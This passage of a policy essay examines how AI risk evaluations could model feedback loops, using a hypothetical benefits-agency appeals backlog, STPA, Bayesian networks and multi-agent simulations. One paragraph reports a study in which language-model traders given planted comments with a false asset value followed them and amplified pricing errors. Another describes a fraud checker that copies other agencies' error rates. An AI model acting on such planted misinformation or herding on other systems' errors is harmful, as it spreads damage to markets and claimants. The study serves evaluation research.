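AI could make one part of such a test easier, because a firm could run its trading agent through the scenario and record what it does instead of asking a manager to predict it. The regulator could then adjust prices and run all the firms' agents again, for many more rounds than people would have time for. The extra rounds matter most when the feedback loop is strong. But a test of trading agents alone would have missed the main surprise in the Bank's exercise, that human lenders would refuse new loans.

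Regulators could look for similar misunderstandings about AI suppliers. Several banks may be counting on the same backup supplier, just as funds had counted on the same cautious banks. To find out whether that supplier could serve them all, regulators would have to include it in the test. Britain created a regime in 2024 for overseeing suppliers critical to finance, but the committee found in January 2026 that the government had made no progress in bringing a major cloud and AI provider into it.

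## How AI evaluations could model these loops

Bank stress tests show that feedback can be modelled, at least roughly. AI evaluators can choose from several methods, and a hypothetical case makes it easier to compare what they would find with each.

### A backlog that outlasts the fault

Suppose a benefits agency makes 100,000 automated decisions a week, and 500 of them lead to appeals. Its staff can clear 1,000 appeals a week, so no backlog builds up. Then a faulty update raises appeals to 1,500 a week. If each extra appeal comes from one wrong decision, the model's error rate has risen by one percentage point.

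A backlog forms, and the people in it call to ask about their cases. Staff who answer calls cannot decide appeals, so each waiting case takes up 0.2 of a clearance every week. If B is the backlog at the start of a week, the backlog at the end is

B(next) = B + appeals − (1,000 − 0.2B).

Starting from zero, the backlog grows to 500, then 1,100, 1,820 and 2,684. After engineers repair the fault, appeals fall back to 500 a week, which leaves staff with 500 clearances to spare. The tipping point is a backlog of 2,500, which uses up all 500 because 0.2 × 2,500 is 500. A smaller backlog shrinks, while a larger one keeps growing even though the AI system is working properly again.

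| End of week | Repaired after 3 weeks | Repaired after 4 weeks | After 3 weeks, if nobody calls | After 4 weeks, if nobody calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 2 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1,820 | 1,820 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 4 | 1,684 | 2,684 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 1,521 | 2,721 | 500 | 1,500 |
| 8 | 808 | 2,882 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 3,159 | 0 | 0 |

The agency recovers from a three-week fault but not from a four-week one, which becomes a metastable failure like the one in Amazon's server manager. The failure would be easy to miss at first, since the backlog grows by only 37 cases in the week after the repair. About 15 weeks after the repair, the backlog passes 5,000, and staff spend all their time on calls. In a model that left out the calls, the backlog would peak at 1,500 cases for the three-week fault and 2,000 for the four-week one, and an assessor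 would conclude only that the longer fault is a third worse.

The loop gain depends on how long people wait. Each week that a case waits takes up 0.2 of a clearance, so a case that waits five weeks takes up one full clearance and delays one other case, which makes the gain 1. The wait is five weeks at the tipping point, where staff clear 500 cases a week from a backlog of 2,500.

A small trial would not have revealed the loop. If the agency had first used the update for a tenth of its decisions, appeals would have risen to 600 a week, and staff could have cleared them all. A backlog forms only when the update handles more than half of the decisions.

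The equation also lets the agency compare remedies, each of which the next table applies separately.

| Change | Tipping point | Longest fault the agency recovers from, in whole weeks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,500 | 3 |
| Staff can clear 1,100 appeals a week | 3,000 | 5 |
| The fault causes 750 extra appeals a week instead of 1,000 | 2,500 | 6 |
| People can check their case online, which halves the calls | 5,000 | 7 |

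An accuracy test could show the benefit of only one of these changes, the reduction in wrong decisions. The most effective change is a web page unrelated to the AI model.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

Nuclear and aerospace engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how likely and severe different accidents are. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) turns this method into a procedure for AI. Assessors work through a list of the system's capabilities, knowledge, access to tools and the areas of life it could affect. For each item, they write scenarios that lead step by step to harm, then assign each scenario one of six severity levels and a broad band of likelihood. A spreadsheet combines the results into a report card.

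Assessors can also use 26 "propagation operators", which describe how a risk spreads or changes between steps. For example, "correlation" covers harm that emerges when many users or copies of a system make similar decisions. Two others come close to feedback. In "entrainment", use of a system puts pressure on other people to use it too, and in "realignment", attempts to correct a system create new faults. But no operator describes damage whose consequences produce more of the same damage. The paper lists feedback loop mapping among the techniques assessors may use, but its pathways run in one direction, from the AI system to the harm.

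For the benefits agency, an assessor could trace a path from the faulty update through wrong refusals and appeals to late payments. A 27th operator for feedback would prompt the assessor to ask whether late payments affect any earlier step, and so to consider the calls. The assessment would not show that the agency has three weeks to repair the fault, because the bands are too broad. Wisakanto and colleagues accept such imprecision to cover more risks, and prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

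That is a sensible choice for a first pass through hundreds of possible harms. However, the operators are optional, and the quicker versions of the procedure omit them. When the paper came out, the spreadsheet was an early version in its first user tests, so there is little evidence yet of what assessors find with it.

### Control-loop analysis

*Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis*, or STPA, treats safety as a problem of control. It grew out of the work of Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* recommends it for risks that involve feedback loops and cascades, and more traditional techniques for risks that follow a straight line. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four stages:

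1. List the losses to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, and what information comes back to them.
3. For each control action, ask whether it could be unsafe to omit it, to take it, to take it at the wrong time, or to continue it for too long or too short a time.
4. Work out why each unsafe action might happen.

At the benefits agency, one control action is to stop the automated decisions and have staff decide by hand. It is unsafe for the agency to fail to do this during the fault, to do it without enough staff for 100,000 decisions a week, or to do it too late, in the fifth week.

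If people usually took a month to appeal, the fourth stage would also show that appeals rise too late to serve as a warning. By then, the agency would already have made four weeks of faulty decisions. Even if it repaired the fault that day, the four weeks of extra appeals still to come would push the backlog past the tipping point. The agency would need a faster warning, such as a weekly check of a random sample of refusals.

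In STPA, "feedback" means information that returns to whoever is in control, which is different from an amplifying loop. But missing or wrong information often lets such a loop run. Google engineers give an example in an article published by USENIX, a computing association. One of Google's programs reduces the computing quota of any service that seems to use less than its share. In 2021 it received a figure for a critical service that was too low, and it calculated a quota far below what the service needed. The system held the change for several weeks so that someone could object, but nobody received a notice. The cut then took effect and caused a major outage. The engineers had paid close attention to how the program calculated quotas but much less to the figures it received.

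Google's teams have since used STPA to find hundreds of hazardous scenarios, with each analysis taking some weeks of engineers' time. Mylius cites an earlier Google trial in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects that had probably contributed to at least four major incidents. These are Google's own assessments of a method it has adopted, but the analyses take little enough time for a large agency to try the method. Google acknowledges that wider use would require more trained analysts.

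STPA is qualitative, so the agency could use it to identify late responses as a hazard, but not to work out how long a delay is dangerous. Mylius argues that expert judgement may be the best available method when data are scarce and the possible harm is severe. But the agency has many appeals to study, so it could use STPA to find the loop and its own records to measure it.

### Bayesian networks over time

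Murray and colleagues acknowledge that fault and event trees are "less good at handling feedback". They chose a standard Bayesian network, whose arrows cannot form a loop, because they had little data and wanted estimates for a single year. The lack of data is a good reason, but the one-year period is a weaker one, since the agency's loop can run 52 times in a year. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses the same kind of network.

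Analysts usually get around this limit by copying each variable for every time step, which produces a *dynamic Bayesian network*. *Temporal Properties of Conditional Independence in Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (2025) explains that the analyst specifies probabilities for the starting state and one set of rules for moving from each step to the next. A computer then applies the rules repeatedly. Engineers have used such networks to study how well transport systems withstand disruption.

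For the agency, suppose engineers have a 30% chance of finding and repairing the fault in any given week. The chance that the fault lasts more than three weeks is 0.7³, or about 34%, and if it does, the backlog passes the tipping point in the fourth week. If better monitoring raises the weekly chance of repair to 50%, the risk falls to 0.5³, or 12.5%. A regulator could compare such a result with a limit.

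The difficulty is that the network needs many probabilities. If the backlog has ten levels, and appeals and staffing have three each, the rules for next week's backlog require 90 rows of ten probabilities, or 900 numbers. Nobody could reliably estimate that many by judgement. The agency could calculate them from its backlog equation, but many institutions have no such equation. Jackson and colleagues warn that large Bayesian networks are hard both to compute and to fill with well-calibrated estimates. One advantage, they point out in their January paper, is that analysts can update a network as new evidence arrives.

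*CENTRY* (2026) extends the idea of updating by treating risk as a hidden state that changes over time. It estimates this risk from interactions between an AI system and its surroundings, and compares the estimate at every step with a "risk budget" that, when exceeded, signals a need to intervene. At the agency, an alarm set at the tipping point of 2,500 cases would come too late, because by then the backlog is growing by more than 800 cases a week. An alarm set at 1,000 would sound at the end of the second week and leave one week for repairs.

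### Simulations with many agents

The agency's loop is simple because the callers respond only to their own wait. When many parties also respond to one another, analysts can simulate each as a separate agent, but they first have to decide which interactions to include. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) presents scenarios and a type of diagram for making that decision. In one scenario, trading agents in a smart electricity grid follow one another and make prices volatile. In another, interactions between agents in a social welfare system lead to implicit social scoring. The paper helps identify risks but does not estimate how likely they are.

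Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, show how a simulation could build on measurements of real AI models. They gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. For each model, they separated the part of its trades that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value from everything else it did. If this remaining behaviour were unrelated across models, it would mostly cancel out in a large group. If it has variance σ² in each model and an average correlation of ρ between models, the variance of the average across N models is

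(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Adding more models shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged. Ross and colleagues put the variance of a single model at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010, which implies a ρ of about 0.48. The average of any number of such models is therefore no steadier than the average of about two independent models.

Pairs of more capable models behaved more alike, but whether both models came from the same company made no significant difference. This result is tentative because the 21 pairs come from only seven models, so one unusual model would affect six pairs.

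The researchers then simulated a market in which language models gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. Prices stayed closer to the asset's true value as the share of AI traders rose. But when every AI trader also received comments claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high, more AI traders made prices less accurate. In a market of only AI traders, the average pricing error reached five to seven times the baseline. The comments told the models to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly measured how readily they follow instructions. Even so, a test that used only accurate information would not have revealed this loss of accuracy.

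A simulation of the benefits agency could include AI agents that act for claimants. If they appealed every refusal and asked for an update every morning, each waiting case might take up far more than 0.2 of a clearance. The agency's past records would not show this, because they cover claimants who had to make the calls themselves.

### Exercises with the institutions

Evaluators can also ask the institutions what they would do, as the Bank of England did with about 50 financial firms. An exercise for the benefits agency could include its AI supplier, the tribunal that hears further appeals, and charities that advise claimants. The organisers would give them all the same faulty update, collect their plans for each week, and look for conflicts. They might find that the supplier plans to restore the previous version of the model, which doesn't work with the agency's new forms, or that the agency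 and the tribunal both expect to borrow the same staff.

Mylius suggests that AI companies should share the scenarios from their STPA work with governments, which could use them in exercises and incident response plans. The main drawback of exercises is that each takes months to organise and covers only one or two scenarios. An agency may have replaced its AI model by the time the results are ready.

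### What a model evaluation could measure

All these methods need information about the AI model that ordinary accuracy tests do not provide. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The tool seemed accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. A test that counted the alerts each doctor would receive might have revealed the overload before any hospital used the tool.

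The table lists measurements that developers could add to their evaluations.

| What to measure | How to test it | What it helps to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that coincide | Run the same cases through several models and deployments, and compare the wrong answers | How many institutions one fault would hit |
| Response to other systems | Vary what the model learns about their decisions | How strongly systems follow one another |
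| Response to shared false information | Give many copies the same misleading report | Whether the model can start to amplify a shock |
| Response to its own past errors | Put earlier wrong decisions into the records it reads | Whether errors lead to more errors |
| Retries | Make an outside service fail, and count the requests | The extra load during an outage |
| Demand for human work | Count the cases it refers to staff under normal and unusual conditions | How soon staff would run out of time |
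| Visibility of errors | Ask clerks and claimants to spot wrong outputs | How long a fault would last |

Evaluators need to compare models' actual answers to find out whether their errors coincide, because knowing who made each model is not enough. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that a model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. A study of AI judging panels, *Nine judges, two effective votes*, cited in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), describes the same problem. Evaluators should also compare deployments of the same model, since different instructions and records may lead it to make different mistakes.

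A model's response to other systems is also simple to measure. Suppose a fraud checker wrongly flags 2% of honest claims when told that other agencies flagged none of theirs, and 5% when told that they flagged 10%. Its error rate rises by 3 percentage points for a 10-point rise in the other agencies' flag rate, a slope of 0.3. If every agency used this checker and shared its results, the error rate would settle at 2/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.9%. The slope plays the same role as the deference between agents in the theory of Nagaraj and Lee. Evaluators should repeat the test under stressful conditions, because deference may rise. They should also use claims for which the other agencies' decisions give no useful evidence, since a model should flag more claims when given evidence of a real fraud ring.

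### Objections to modelling the loops

The benefits agency could estimate its loop gain from ordinary records, although the most common objection is that nobody can estimate it. The agency's staff cleared 1,000 cases in the week that began with no backlog, 900 when 500 cases were waiting, and 780 when 1,100 were waiting. Every 100 waiting cases therefore reduced clearances by 20, which gives a loop gain of 0.2 before the repair deadline passes. Real records would be less tidy, but a busy season in an earlier year could supply similar evidence.

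A rough estimate can also be good enough for a decision. If each waiting case takes up 0.15 of a clearance, the agency can recover from a four-week fault. At 0.2 or 0.25, it can recover from a three-week fault, and at 0.3, from a two-week fault. An agency that is unsure which figure is right can plan to repair any fault within two weeks. It should not publish a precise forecast of the total damage, because the forecast would be very uncertain near the tipping point. The objection is much stronger for loops that have never occurred, such as a run on a bank by AI agents, where any range for the gain is partly a guess.

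Another objection is that the number of possible loops is unlimited. Studying them one at a time can also mislead. Suppose each unit of delay at the agency causes another 0.5 units there and 0.3 at the tribunal, and each unit at the tribunal causes 0.5 there and 0.3 at the agency. An assessor who studied either institution alone would find a gain of 0.5 and an amplification factor of 2. But if both start with one unit of delay, each has 0.8 in the next round, so the combined gain is 0.8 and the factor is 5. Mathematicians call this combined gain the *spectral radius*, and Nagaraj and Lee use it to identify when cascades among AI agents become self-sustaining.

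The same calculation shows why assessors can leave out most loops. Adding a third institution that also has a gain of 0.5, but exchanges only 0.01 units with each of the others, raises the combined gain from 0.8 to about 0.801. Assessors can therefore concentrate on strong links and look for them by asking what would run out first, such as staff time, cash or computing capacity. They will still miss some, and weak links matter more when the combined gain is already close to 1.

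The objection that simulated institutions may not behave like real ones is harder to answer. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026), a study of simulated AI agents in simplified financial settings, states that its results are not forecasts of real crises. Evaluators could require a simulation to reproduce a past episode that its designers did not use to build it, and could check its most alarming results in an exercise with real staff. Neither step would prove that the simulation can predict a new kind of crisis. But an assessment that leaves out institutions' responses in effect assumes that those responses do not change the damage. At the benefits agency, a rough guess about the calls would be better than that assumption.

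### Developers, deployers and regulators

Touzet and colleagues outline one way to divide the work. Developers would model the risks of their systems, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with limits on acceptable risk before allowing a system into use. Jackson and colleagues treat who should build and check risk models as an open question.

For feedback loops, the outline needs a larger role for *deployers*, the organisations that put an AI system to use, because developers cannot see their customers' backlogs or spare staff. Neither developers nor deployers can see whether ten other agencies rely on the same model and the same temporary staff. The table divides the roles by what each party can observe.

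| Who | Main task | Incident data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Measure the model's behaviour, including shared errors and retries | From deployers: when wrong outputs began, who noticed them, and what staff did next |
| Deployers | Measure backlogs, spare capacity and the effect of switching the system off | From developers: the dates of updates, known faults and when a repair took effect |
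| Regulators | Combine the results, look for shared suppliers and conflicting plans, and run exercises | From both: matching timelines in a common format, including near misses |

An outsider could estimate the benefits agency's loop from just five weekly figures: decisions, appeals, clearances, waiting cases and repeat calls. A small council without analysts could send these figures to its regulator, which could do the calculation for many councils at once. Investigators could also use CAST, a companion method to STPA, to reconstruct why the controls failed. Mylius notes that others have applied CAST to the Fukushima nuclear disaster and the 2008 financial crisis.

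Each party also has a reason to leave things out. A developer may prefer to blame the customer's staffing, and an agency may not want to publish its backlog, so independent auditors would need access to both sets of records. Regulators could encourage reporting by being more lenient when a party promptly discloses a near miss than when a fault comes to light later.

Some researchers would put more effort into preparing institutions to withstand failures of any kind. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) observed that many approaches to AI risk focus on identifying dangerous capabilities and changing how developers build and release AI systems. It called on governments, industry and others to also increase society's ability to adapt. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that resilience is the most neglected defence against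 AI risks and "must become central". They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on what the models can do. In their view, existing institutions are an important source of stability but need serious reform.

The benefits agency example supports their argument, because extra staff and fewer calls would help with any fault that raised appeals, including one no evaluator had imagined. But the agency would still need a model of the loop to choose between the two measures and to justify its spare capacity. Its staff could clear twice as many appeals as arrive in a normal week, which looks wasteful. If the agency cut its capacity from 1,000 appeals a week to 700, nobody would wait longer in a normal week, but the longest fault it could recover from would last one week instead of three.
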